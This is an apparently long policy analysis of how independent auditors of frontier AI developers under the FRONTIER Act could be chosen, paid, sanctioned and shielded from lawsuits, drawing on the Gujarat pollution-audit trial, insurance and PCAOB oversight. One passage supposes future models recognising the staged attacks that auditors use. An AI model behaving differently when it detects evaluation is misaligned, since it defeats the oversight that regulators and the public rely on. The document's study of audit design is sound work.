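The best evidence that these arrangements matter comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where the most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution since 1996. Each plant hired and paid a certified private auditor. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

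Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably weren't taking all of them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the state regulator's help in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to the new system for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

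The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these backchecks most closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

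Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the plants that had kept the old system. For dust and soot from boilers, auditors reported that 7% of readings were above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

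The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the researchers had assigned them. This makes it unlikely that the new system had merely attracted more honest auditors.

The plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, with most of the improvement in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

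The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from honest reports, made nearly all the reductions. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

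The trial can't show which of the four parts produced the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution rose sharply just when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant can bribe an assigned auditor if nobody checks the readings, and checks do little if a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win the next contract. In 2015 the regulator issued guidelines requiring random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

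### From 473 factories to six AI developers

Random assignment would work even with very few companies. If the government had licensed three IVOs, it could assign each one two of the six developers by lot. No IVO could then win clients by being lenient or lose them by being strict. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as it would with a frontier developer. A three-year assignment that the developer could not cancel would give an IVO time to learn the company's systems and then use what it had learned.

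Backchecks would be harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment. A second IVO could also repeat a test on a saved copy of a model or try to get past the same filter. But no instrument can measure whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If two IVOs' estimates differed tenfold, nobody could tell which deserved the accuracy bonus. The government could pay bonuses for finding faults that its staff had planted in test models, but not for reaching the right verdict.

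The FRONTIER Act already partly provides for backchecks. The Under Secretary can order a licensed IVO to reproduce or validate an earlier assessment, and the Act doesn't clearly require that IVO to be the one the developer hired. If six developers each received two reports a year, checking one report in five, as in Gujarat, would mean two or three checks a year. However, with only three IVOs, each would be checking rivals that would soon check it, so they might be lenient with each other. The engineering colleges that did the rechecks in Gujarat never competed for the plants' business, and government testers wouldn't compete for the developers' business either.

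Honest reports might also have less effect in AI than they did in Gujarat, where a bad pollution reading could lead to a plant's closure. The FRONTIER Act doesn't clearly require a developer to carry out an IVO's recommendations.

A few well-known IVOs might be more honest than Gujarat's 42 audit firms because each would have a more valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that recent American experience, including that of the credit-rating agencies, suggests that having few auditors is not enough to keep them honest. AI auditors also have few potential clients, which gives each client more power over its auditor. The trial therefore provides strong evidence that letting clients choose and pay their auditors can corrupt audits, but weaker evidence about how well its remedy would work in AI.

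### Could insurers do it instead?

LawAI would prefer the government to require AI developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that is too lenient has to pay the victims if the model later causes a disaster, whereas a lenient auditor keeps its fee. The insurer therefore has a reason to inspect the developer carefully, charge more for dangerous models and refuse to cover the most dangerous ones. It could hire the same experts who would otherwise work for an IVO, but it would want them to find problems.

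Insurers may also invest in safety that no single client would pay for. A post from the Institute for Law & AI, written by someone who works for an AI insurance start-up, uses fire as an example. Making a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, a benefit that the homeowner ignores but that a company insuring the whole street mostly captures. An insurer that covered several AI developers might likewise pay for research into better safeguards for all of them.

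The proposal works only if the law makes developers pay for harm done with their models. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) warns that insurance without liability probably won't make companies bear the costs they impose on others. If a court would not hold a developer responsible for an attack that a stranger carried out with its model, the insurer would owe nothing and would have no reason to prevent the attack. Recent legislation does little to help. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that California's SB 53, unlike an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, does not focus on making companies liable for harm.

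Insurers have almost no past claims from which to price a rare catastrophe. Suppose an insurer believes that a model has a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of causing a disaster, but the true chance is 1 in 100. The insurer charges far too little, wins many clients, and still has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim on that model (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). A more careful competitor would lose business throughout that decade. Insurers could therefore have their own race to the bottom, and the managers responsible could collect their bonuses long before the losses arrived.

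Many insurers would rather avoid the risk. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their cover for mistakes by AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Another insurer, Mosaic, called the technology too much of a "black box". Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which is sympathetic to the idea, concedes that insurers can't effectively encourage good behaviour when they can't model a technology's risks.

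Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says the market took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers learned to price the risk but never developed the verification methods they needed to make clients safer.

Insurers can't cover losses larger than their capital, and in practice policy limits are far lower. The pandemic in the earlier example, which killed a million people, caused a loss of about $13 trillion. All American property and casualty insurers together hold roughly $1 trillion of capital, and they need most of it for hurricanes, car crashes and other claims.

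The limit also weakens the insurer's incentive to prevent the disaster. Suppose the developer in that example has a policy that pays up to $10 billion. A $10 million monitoring system would cut the chance of the pandemic from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, reducing the insurer's expected payments from $10 million a year to $1 million. The insurer would save $9 million, which is less than the system's price, while the public would avoid $11.7 billion in expected losses. With a $100 billion policy, the insurer would insist on the system, but it is hard to see who would sell such a policy.

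More money could come from the government or from investors. CSIS proposes a federal backstop for losses too large and too closely linked for private insurers to absorb. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors might put $500 million into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets while the developer pays them a regular return. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose it. This guarantees that the $500 million exists, but investors have no better data than insurers and, like them, are concerned only with losses up to the amount they have committed.

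Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure developers against AI disasters under a compulsory scheme and charge each one according to its risk. This would let the government reward safer models directly. But someone would have to estimate the risk before setting the price, which was supposed to be the auditor's job. Trout also accepts that even governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe.

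For fraud, software failures and smaller cyberattacks, compulsory insurance would be a good addition to audits, since claims are frequent enough for insurers to learn from. It would be a poor replacement for audits of catastrophic risk, because the incentive LawAI wants is weakest for the largest disasters and the insurer would need a competent technical assessment anyway.

### Other ways to choose and pay

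| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developer | Developer | The auditor wants to be rehired |
| Rotation | Developer, for a limited term | Developer | The auditor wants other developers to hire it next |
| Pooled fees alone | Developer | All developers, through a levy | Developers still look for leniency |
| Random assignment with pooled fees | A lottery | All developers, through a levy | Job offers; no reward for good work |
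| Government payment | Officials | Taxpayers | Officials' wishes and the yearly budget |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through its premiums | The insurer ignores losses above its limit |

Rotation is the easiest change to make, since the Under Secretary could probably require it under the power to write conflict-of-interest rules. An auditor in the last year of a fixed term has no renewal to protect, but it may want work from the other five developers, who will have noticed how it treated this one. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years in a row at each plant, and false reporting was still widespread. Rotation also loses the auditor's knowledge of the developer, so it works better with long terms than short ones.

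Pooled fees stop a developer from rewarding its auditor with a higher payment. But they do little unless someone else chooses the auditor, because the developer can otherwise pick one it expects to be lenient. A levy would also be cheap. If a thorough assessment cost $5 million a year, assessing six developers would cost $30 million, or at most 0.15% of what companies of that size must spend on AI to fall into the Act's top tier.

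If taxpayers paid instead, the auditors would depend on Congress for their income, and a future Congress could quietly end the assessments by cutting the budget. It would also be odd to ask the public to pay for inspecting some of the richest companies in the world. If officials chose the auditors, they could send the strictest IVO to a company they disliked and the most lenient to one they favoured. A lottery would prevent this, and California's ASSURE Act would be safer if the state used one to assign its evaluators.

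The best objection to a lottery is that it removes the competition that was supposed to improve auditors' methods. If every licensed IVO gets two clients whatever it does, it has little reason to invest in better tests. The government could restore some competition by giving more clients to IVOs that caught more planted faults in blind trials. Developers would also need a way to reject an auditor for a good reason, such as a conflict of interest or a record of leaking secrets. An independent official would have to rule on each rejection, because otherwise each developer would reject auditors until it got the one it wanted.

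Backchecks by government testers, and a ban on auditors taking jobs with a developer for a year or two after assessing it, would address much of the pressure that remains under a lottery. Brundage and colleagues are more cautious and do not recommend a payment method, because there is so little evidence on the alternatives. But letting developers choose and pay their own auditors has no better evidence behind it, and it failed badly in Gujarat. Congress would have to change the FRONTIER Act to introduce a lottery, because the current text requires each developer to retain its own IVO.

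## How an auditor loses its licence, and what else can punish it

Losing its licence is almost the only penalty an IVO faces for poor work under the FRONTIER Act. The Act doesn't fine IVOs, and it protects them from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe. The developer pays the IVO and may prefer a lenient assessment, so the IVO's main reason to be strict is that the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could take away its licence.

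### Six grounds for revocation

The text before the U.S. House of Representatives requires the Under Secretary to revoke a licence after making any one of six findings:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate. It might, for example, name a virologist who never agreed to work there.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work, such as by dropping the staff interviews it promised.
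- A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry, for instance when a developer's largest shareholder buys it.
- Models it verified fall short of the acceptable-risk standard, or did so in the past, unless the IVO can show that the developer ignored its advice.
- Changes in technology have made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to comply with its duties under the Act's section on IVOs.

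The last ground has no exception for small breaches. Under a literal reading of the Act, an IVO that gave its opinion on a developer's reply a day late would face the same penalty as one that lied. The Under Secretary would presumably overlook the late opinion, but could do so only by declining to make the finding.

An IVO can also lose its licence because its methods have become obsolete, even if it has done nothing wrong. This could happen to several IVOs at once. If next year's models could recognise the staged attacks that every IVO used, the Under Secretary might have to revoke every licence.

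The Act leaves most of the procedure to regulations. Expert panels advise on revocations, but nobody has a duty to investigate an IVO or a deadline for acting on a complaint. The Administrative Procedure Act fills part of the gap by usually requiring an agency to tell a licence holder in writing what is wrong, and give it a chance to comply, before starting proceedings to revoke the licence. It makes exceptions for wilful violations and for cases where public safety or another public interest requires otherwise. An IVO would therefore usually get a chance to replace outdated tests, though it could hardly undo having missed a dangerous fault.

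### When the developer ignored the advice

The fourth ground matters most because it is the only one that depends on whether the models turned out to be safe enough. Fathom praises the Act for letting the government revoke a licence when an auditor's work "does not hold up in the field".

An IVO has a defence if it can prove that it identified the relevant fault in a report and recommended a remedy that would have been adequate, and that the model fell short because the developer didn't apply the remedy, not because of any deficiency in the IVO's own work.

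In the earlier example, an IVO advised a developer to detect linked accounts and to block advanced biology questions until the detection worked. If the developer left the questions unblocked and terrorists got help with a weapon by splitting their request between several accounts, the IVO would have a strong defence. Its defence would be much weaker if the terrorists had instead used a stolen employee password and the IVO had never examined the company's passwords, even though the developer had also ignored its advice.

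The IVO would probably lose the defence too if its opinion on the developer's reply had accepted the decision to leave the questions unblocked. The Act thus usefully gives an IVO a reason to reject a client's weak promise.

The Act doesn't define "verified", which may cause trouble because IVOs assess a developer's practices without certifying models. An IVO that had called a model's safeguards inadequate in every report could argue that it never verified the model. But on that reading the IVO wouldn't need the defence, so the drafters probably meant any model that an IVO had assessed.

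### Bad auditor or bad luck?

Suppose an IVO assesses a model that brings $50 billion of benefits a year. The main danger is that it will help someone attack the electricity grid and do $200 billion of damage. The IVO puts the chance at 1 in 50 a year, so the expected loss is $4 billion a year and the model passes. It would fail only if the chance were above 1 in 4. Eight months later, attackers use the model to bring down the grid.

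The attack doesn't prove that the IVO was wrong, because events with a 1 in 50 chance do happen. But it is evidence. Suppose that beforehand the Under Secretary was 90% confident in the IVO's estimate, and thought there was a 10% possibility that the real chance was 1 in 2. By Bayes' rule, the attack should reduce that confidence to about 26%:

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.26

If the Under Secretary had started out 99% confident, they would be about 80% confident after the attack. The same attack could therefore justify revoking an IVO's licence if its record was mediocre but not if it was excellent.

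Some blameless IVOs will probably face this problem. If six developers each had a model with this risk, there would be about a 70% chance of at least one such attack within ten years (1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70), even if every IVO had done its job perfectly. The Act accepts that risk when a model's benefits are large enough, so treating every catastrophe as a failed assessment would be inconsistent.

The Under Secretary would do better to look at the attackers' method. A competent IVO should already have tried a trick from a published paper, but it may have done nothing wrong if the attackers invented something that surprised every expert. The Act's defence applies only if the IVO reported the fault, so it doesn't cover one that nobody could have found. The IVO would have a better argument from the Act's definitions. A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable", and the test weighs a model's "anticipated"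 benefits. Both words suggest that the Under Secretary should judge the model by what people could have known at the time.

Most people find it difficult to judge a decision by what was known beforehand once they know how things turned out. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should take a precaution against flooding. About three-quarters of those deciding in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Most of those who learned that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent. An Under Secretary facing angry members of Congress after a blackout would be under much more pressure to find someone at fault than the people in the experiment were.

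Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight under the Act begins too late without records made at the time. The Act requires IVOs and developers to keep each full report and its supporting materials for at least five years, but it doesn't require an IVO to record its estimate of the risk. If the IVO in the example had recorded "1 in 50" and its reasons, the Under Secretary could examine the reasoning and not just the result.

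### Reports written to protect the auditor

An IVO can protect its licence by reporting every fault it can think of. If it lists 200 faults with a remedy for each, it can show after almost any disaster that it had identified the problem and recommended a fix. Each extra recommendation takes the IVO very little work, but the developer has only 14 days to answer all of them and will naturally start with the cheap ones. The most important recommendation, perhaps to move the model's weights to more secure servers, might be far down the list.

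The IVO also wants to keep its client, so it might write a reassuring assessment to please the developer and put the long list at the back to protect its licence.

The Under Secretary could discourage this without a new law. The Act calls for corrective actions that are "necessary" to reach an acceptable level of risk, and the lead partner must certify that the report is accurate, so a partner who thinks 190 of the 200 recommendations are optional shouldn't sign. The regulations could also require IVOs to rank their recommendations. The Under Secretary could then treat a buried warning as a deficiency in the IVO's work, which would defeat the defence.

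The threat of revocation may also discourage IVOs from admitting mistakes. An IVO that realises its report missed a serious fault must file a supplemental report, but doing so gives the Under Secretary evidence that the original assessment was deficient. If it stays silent, it breaks the law but may go unnoticed. The FAA addresses a similar problem by generally waiving the penalty for a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days. The Under Secretary could likewise be lenient with an IVO that promptly corrected an honest mistake, unless it kept making them.

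### Immunity from lawsuits

An IVO that was licensed when it assessed a model is immune from all claims for losses from a catastrophic risk of that model, even if it later loses its licence. The sponsors' section-by-section summary, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, mentions the penalties for developers but not this immunity.

The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct. If attackers brought down the grid, an electricity company that lost $1 billion of equipment couldn't sue the IVO even if the IVO had faked its tests.

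The Act takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. It requires that the defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. Recklessness isn't enough, so if an IVO had done almost no testing because it was short of staff, the families of people who died might be unable to prove a wrongful purpose.

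People suing an IVO would also need "clear and convincing" evidence, a much stricter standard than the usual "more likely than not". They couldn't demand the IVO's internal documents until it had had a chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled on any such request. They would lose automatically if the IVO had followed its duties under the Act and the Under Secretary's rules and recommendations. The FRONTIER Act also lacks a fund like the one the 2005 law created to compensate people injured by the products it covers, though victims could still sue the developer.

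IVOs have good reason to be given some protection from liability, because their expected liability could far exceed their fees. Suppose an IVO earns $5 million a year from the developer in the grid example. If the attack had a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year, and a court then had a 1 in 100 chance of making the IVO pay for all the damage, the IVO's expected liability would be $40 million a year, eight times its fee. Few insurers would want to cover that, and even an unsuccessful lawsuit could ruin the IVO.

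An IVO can't pay more than it has, though. A small organisation with $3 million might accept the risk and close if disaster struck, while a large accounting firm would have far more to lose. Without immunity, the most likely auditors might therefore be organisations too poor to be worth suing. Victims would get little compensation, and the threat of a lawsuit would give these auditors little reason to be careful.

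The Act's immunity is much broader than this problem requires. Criminal law would still apply to lies in IVOs' reports, since those go to the Under Secretary and it is a federal crime to knowingly lie to the government about something important. But carelessness isn't a crime, and it will probably be more common among IVOs than dishonesty.

Firms that carry out compliance audits get no immunity, although their job is easier than an IVO's. An IVO's subcontractors may not have it either, because the Act grants it to licensed IVOs and subcontractors don't need a licence. A biosecurity laboratory might refuse to work as a subcontractor for that reason.

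Congress could instead let victims sue an IVO for gross negligence, with damages limited to perhaps ten times its annual fee, or $50 million in the example. That would hardly compensate the victims of a catastrophe, but an insurer could probably cover it and would want to check the IVO's methods first. The IVO would then have a reason to be careful even if it didn't expect the Under Secretary to act.

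### Too few auditors to punish

King describes the threat of losing a licence as a "stark binary incentive" to do rigorous work, but it is an incentive only if IVOs believe the threat. Suppose there are three IVOs, each auditing two of the six top-tier developers. If the Under Secretary revoked one licence, two of those developers would have no auditor. The Act gives them no extra time to find another, so each could face daily penalties through no fault of its own. The other two IVOs would each have to expand from two top-tier clients to three almost immediately. They could hire the failed IVO's staff, as rival accounting firms did after Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, but some of those people might have caused the problem. The Under Secretary would then be even more reluctant to revoke either remaining IVO's licence.

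Suppose an IVO could save $1 million a year by skipping its hardest tests, with a 20% chance that the government would find out. Suppose also that its licence was worth $20 million in future profits. If discovery always led to revocation, skipping the tests would cost the IVO an expected $4 million, so it would run them. But if the IVO expected the Under Secretary to revoke the licence after only one discovery in ten, the expected cost would be $400,000, and it would save money by skipping the tests. A $6 million fine imposed after every discovery would be a better deterrent, because its expected cost would be $1.2 million.

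Revocation is compulsory once the Under Secretary makes the finding, perhaps because Congress wanted to stop officials from avoiding a hard decision. But the Under Secretary still decides whether to make it, and an official who knows that revocation would leave two developers without an auditor has a strong motive not to make that finding.

King also expects IVOs to protect their reputations, because developers will avoid any that are slow, incompetent or expensive. This may not discourage leniency, since a lenient IVO could still be quick, competent and cheap.

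When an IVO loses its licence, the Act doesn't cancel its old reports or require developers to tell the public about the loss. The Under Secretary can order another IVO to repeat the assessments. This would be essential if the first IVO had lied, but probably unnecessary if it had lost its licence over a recent change of ownership. The Act doesn't stop the owners from starting a new company and applying for another licence, or the lead partner from joining a rival.

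### How the states punish auditors

| Scheme | How an auditor loses its status | Lesser sanctions | Can it still audit AI developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Compulsory revocation after any of six findings | None in the bill | Yes, but only for compliance |
| California SB 813 | The agency decides, under procedures it has yet to write | Suspension | Yes, if it stays on the state register |
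| California AB 1405 | The agency may remove it from the register for a violation | Referral to the attorney general or another authority | Not for audits that the law covers, from 2029 |
| Connecticut pilot | The commissioner may revoke its approval on any of five grounds | Suspension | Yes, but outside the pilot |

A 2025 version of California's SB 813, which the law firm Pillsbury summarised, gave certifiers renewable three-year terms. An official could therefore remove a weak certifier by letting its term end, without having to prove that it had caused any harm. The enacted law has no fixed term. According to the text on GovBuddy, the Government Operations Agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. They must cover departures from appropriate standards, misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that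 casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. All of these grounds concern how the IVO behaved, so a careful IVO would be unlikely to lose its designation over a disaster and might keep it for years even if its method was useless.

The penalty under AB 1405 is more severe, because from 2029 an auditor will need to be on the register to work. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a website for reporting auditors' misconduct and a ban on auditors retaliating against employees who blow the whistle. These may do more good than a larger penalty, since an auditor's own staff are most likely to know that it skipped a test. The FRONTIER Act gives an IVO's staff no such protection. If the agency decides that a licensed accountant has broken AB 1405, it must notify the state's Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back, so one bad AI audit could put the accountant's whole career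 at risk.

Connecticut has the best rule for judging an auditor after an incident. Under the General Assembly's pilot, the commissioner of consumer protection can act when a verified model causes the kind of harm the auditor was supposed to prevent, but only if the harm reflects a material deficiency in the auditor's methods. In the grid example, an IVO that missed a published technique could lose its approval. An IVO that missed a completely new technique would be safe under this rule, but the commissioner could still remove it under another if its participation were no longer in the public interest.

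Connecticut also encourages developers to make the changes their auditors require. A developer sued for injury or property damage can normally use its verification as evidence, but not if it failed to make one of those changes. The pilot's rules don't settle whether a developer can keep using the evidence after its auditor loses approval.

### Smaller penalties

Fathom wants the government to have more ways to push developers to fix their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. The Under Secretary needs more ways to correct IVOs for much the same reason.

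Some smaller penalties could come from regulations. The Under Secretary must write rules on corrective action and loss of licences, and could probably use them to put an IVO on probation or stop it from taking new clients. A ban on new clients would cost the IVO money without leaving any developer uncovered. Fines would need a change to the Act, because an agency can't impose a penalty that Congress hasn't authorised. The sixth ground for revocation would also have to change, because it covers any breach of an IVO's duties and so leaves almost no misconduct that would get only a smaller penalty.

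Congress could keep revocation mandatory for deliberate deception and loss of independence, and let the Under Secretary choose the penalty for everything else. One useful penalty would be to suspend an IVO's licence for a single type of risk. If its biology team had done bad work, another IVO could take over that part of the assessment while the first continued to assess the risk of cyberattacks. Congress could also let the Under Secretary ban the responsible partner from signing reports, which would punish the person at fault without closing the organisation.

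Fines are a weaker punishment when there are few IVOs, because an IVO whose clients have little choice of auditor could raise its fees to cover the fine. So revocation would still have to be a real possibility for an IVO that kept doing bad work. Its clients would need time to replace it, and 90 days would be reasonable, since the Act already gives that long to a company that enters the top tier after the system is running. Government testers could assess the clients in the meantime.

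## What financial auditing shows

Every American public company must pay a private firm to audit its accounts, and investors who have no contract with the auditor rely on its opinion. The FRONTIER Act would set up a similar arrangement for AI, but financial auditing has a much longer record. Until 2002, accountants mostly regulated themselves. That ended with the collapse of the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

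### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron had hidden debts and losses in partnerships, some of them run by its own chief financial officer. In late 2001 it admitted overstating its profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy, then the largest in American history. Its auditor, Andersen, had approved its accounts every year. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, and Andersen's partners thought the total might reach $100 million a year.

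At least one Andersen accountant, Carl Bass, had criticised several of Enron's transactions. He belonged to a group that advised the firm's auditors on difficult questions. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off its Enron work. An IVO could fail in the same way if the partner responsible for a developer could overrule the biologist who had found a flaw in the filter.

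The profession's own checks didn't help. The big accounting firms reviewed one another every three years, and in January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that Deloitte had given its quality controls a clean report.

Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, was looking into the company. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but that was too late to save the firm, which had once employed about 85,000 people.

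Ten days after Andersen's conviction, WorldCom, a telephone company the firm had also audited, admitted to $3.8 billion of false accounting. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act a month later, with only three members voting against it.

### How the accounting board works

The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit corporation that oversees the firms that audit public companies. The SEC appoints its five members, exactly two of whom must be accountants, and approves its budget and standards. According to Cooley's *The Coming SEC-PCAOB Merger?*, most of its money comes from a charge on the largest public companies, so it doesn't depend on the auditors or on a yearly vote in Congress.

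| Control | Accounting firms | IVOs under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to work | Registration with the board | A licence based on a detailed plan |
| Checks on past work | Regular inspections by the board's staff | No regular inspections; the Under Secretary can have another IVO repeat an assessment |
| Standards | The board writes them | The Under Secretary writes minimum requirements |
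| Penalties | Fines, censure, bans on individuals, revocation | Revocation |
| Side business | The Act bans most consulting for audit clients | The bill leaves this to regulations |
| Rotation | The lead partner must leave after five years | None |

Registration is much easier to get than an IVO's licence would be, because the board doesn't approve a firm's methods in advance. A firm can ask to leave the register, or the board can revoke its registration as a punishment. Under a notice in the Federal Register, the board can also treat a firm as having asked to leave if it files no annual reports and pays no fees for two years in a row. *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the board moved to take 97 firms off the register, the largest such group in its history.

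The board puts most of its effort into inspections. It inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years otherwise. Inspectors choose a sample of audits, mostly risky ones, and read parts of the auditor's files. Their most serious finding, a "Part I.A deficiency", means the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence. Suppose a company reports $40 million of goods in a warehouse, and the auditor accepts a spreadsheet without visiting. That could be a deficiency even if all the goods are there. Inspectors therefore don't have to work out what the accounts should have said, which makes their job much easier.

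The board publishes these findings, but it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This gives the firm a good reason to fix them, but it also means investors may never learn about a fault that affected hundreds of audits.

The board's fines vary widely. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million because hundreds of its staff had cheated on training exams. Mondaq's *PCAOB sanctions Chinese public accounting firm for violations of PCAOB reporting* describes a case in which the board revoked the registration of a firm that had filed reports late and refused to cooperate with investigators. The board waived a $50,000 fine in that case after considering the firm's finances.

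Sarbanes-Oxley also tried to make auditors less dependent on their clients. An auditor can't keep a client's books, design its financial systems or value its assets, because it would later have to audit its own work. It can still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee agrees. This committee of independent directors also hires and pays the auditor, so that managers don't choose who checks them. AI developers could have independent directors hire their auditors too, but this would achieve less. Directors represent shareholders, who lose money when accounts are false but would bear little of the harm from an engineered pandemic.

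The rotation rule only requires an accounting firm to change the partners in charge, so the firm can keep the same client for decades. In 2011 the board asked for views on requiring companies to change firms. The House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid such a requirement, and the board dropped the idea. European law generally requires companies to change firms after ten years.

### Do inspections improve audits?

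Several studies suggest that inspecting auditors improves their audits. One of the best comparisons comes from foreign companies listed in the United States. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is supposed to inspect these companies' auditors, but some governments refused to allow it. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not. The two groups did not visibly differ before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection more often reported serious weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and more often warned that a client might go out of business. Their clients also manipulated their earnings less.

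Warnings that a client may not survive are a doubtful measure of audit quality. Aobdia, in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, used the board's inspection data and found more deficiencies in audits that ended with such a warning. Some auditors may issue the warning to protect themselves instead of doing the work. An IVO might list 200 faults for the same reason. Lamoreaux's other two measures don't have this problem.

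DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied what auditors did after a bad inspection. An auditor has to say whether a large company's internal controls work, for example whether one employee could both approve a payment and send it. In 2010 inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46 of 309 audits of such controls, or 15%. DeFond and Lennox found that auditors with higher deficiency rates later reported that more of their clients' controls did not work. Those controls did have problems, so the auditors were not just being more cautious with everyone. These auditors also charged higher fees, probably because they did more work.

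This result is encouraging because, as DeFond and Lennox point out, an auditor that fails a client's controls is more likely to lose the client. Inspections seem to have overcome some of that pressure without changing who chose or paid the auditor.

Investors also seem to have believed the accounts more. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, measured how far a company's share price moved when its profits differed from analysts' forecasts. Investors who trust the figures should react more strongly to the same surprise. After inspections began, the reaction grew by almost 20% compared with foreign companies whose auditors the board was not yet inspecting. The new law also changed many other things, so they looked separately at small American auditors, which the board inspected in different years over a three-year period. Reactions increased there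 too as inspections reached each group. Two of the three researchers had held positions at the board, though it did not fund the study. Investors could be wrong to trust the figures, so this is weaker evidence about the audits themselves.

Inspections may help people beyond those the board was set up to protect. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) examined foreign auditors' work in 55 countries for clients with no American listing. These clients' audits were outside the board's remit, but they improved after the board first inspected the auditors. An IVO might similarly bring better habits from its work for developers that must hire it to its work for smaller ones that volunteer.

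Inspections work less well when auditors know what the inspectors will look at. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, studied the checks that the largest firms carry out on their own partners. Partners could predict when they would be inspected and which of their audits the firm would choose, and their teams concentrated on that audit. KPMG hired former employees of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board's inspectors planned to examine, and went back over the files. It admitted this in 2019 and paid the SEC $50 million.

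These studies show that auditors paid by their clients did better work when someone with no stake in the fee might read their files. The Gujarat trial found the same for pollution auditors, although it also changed who paid them. None of the financial studies shows how many frauds inspections have prevented.

### The board under pressure

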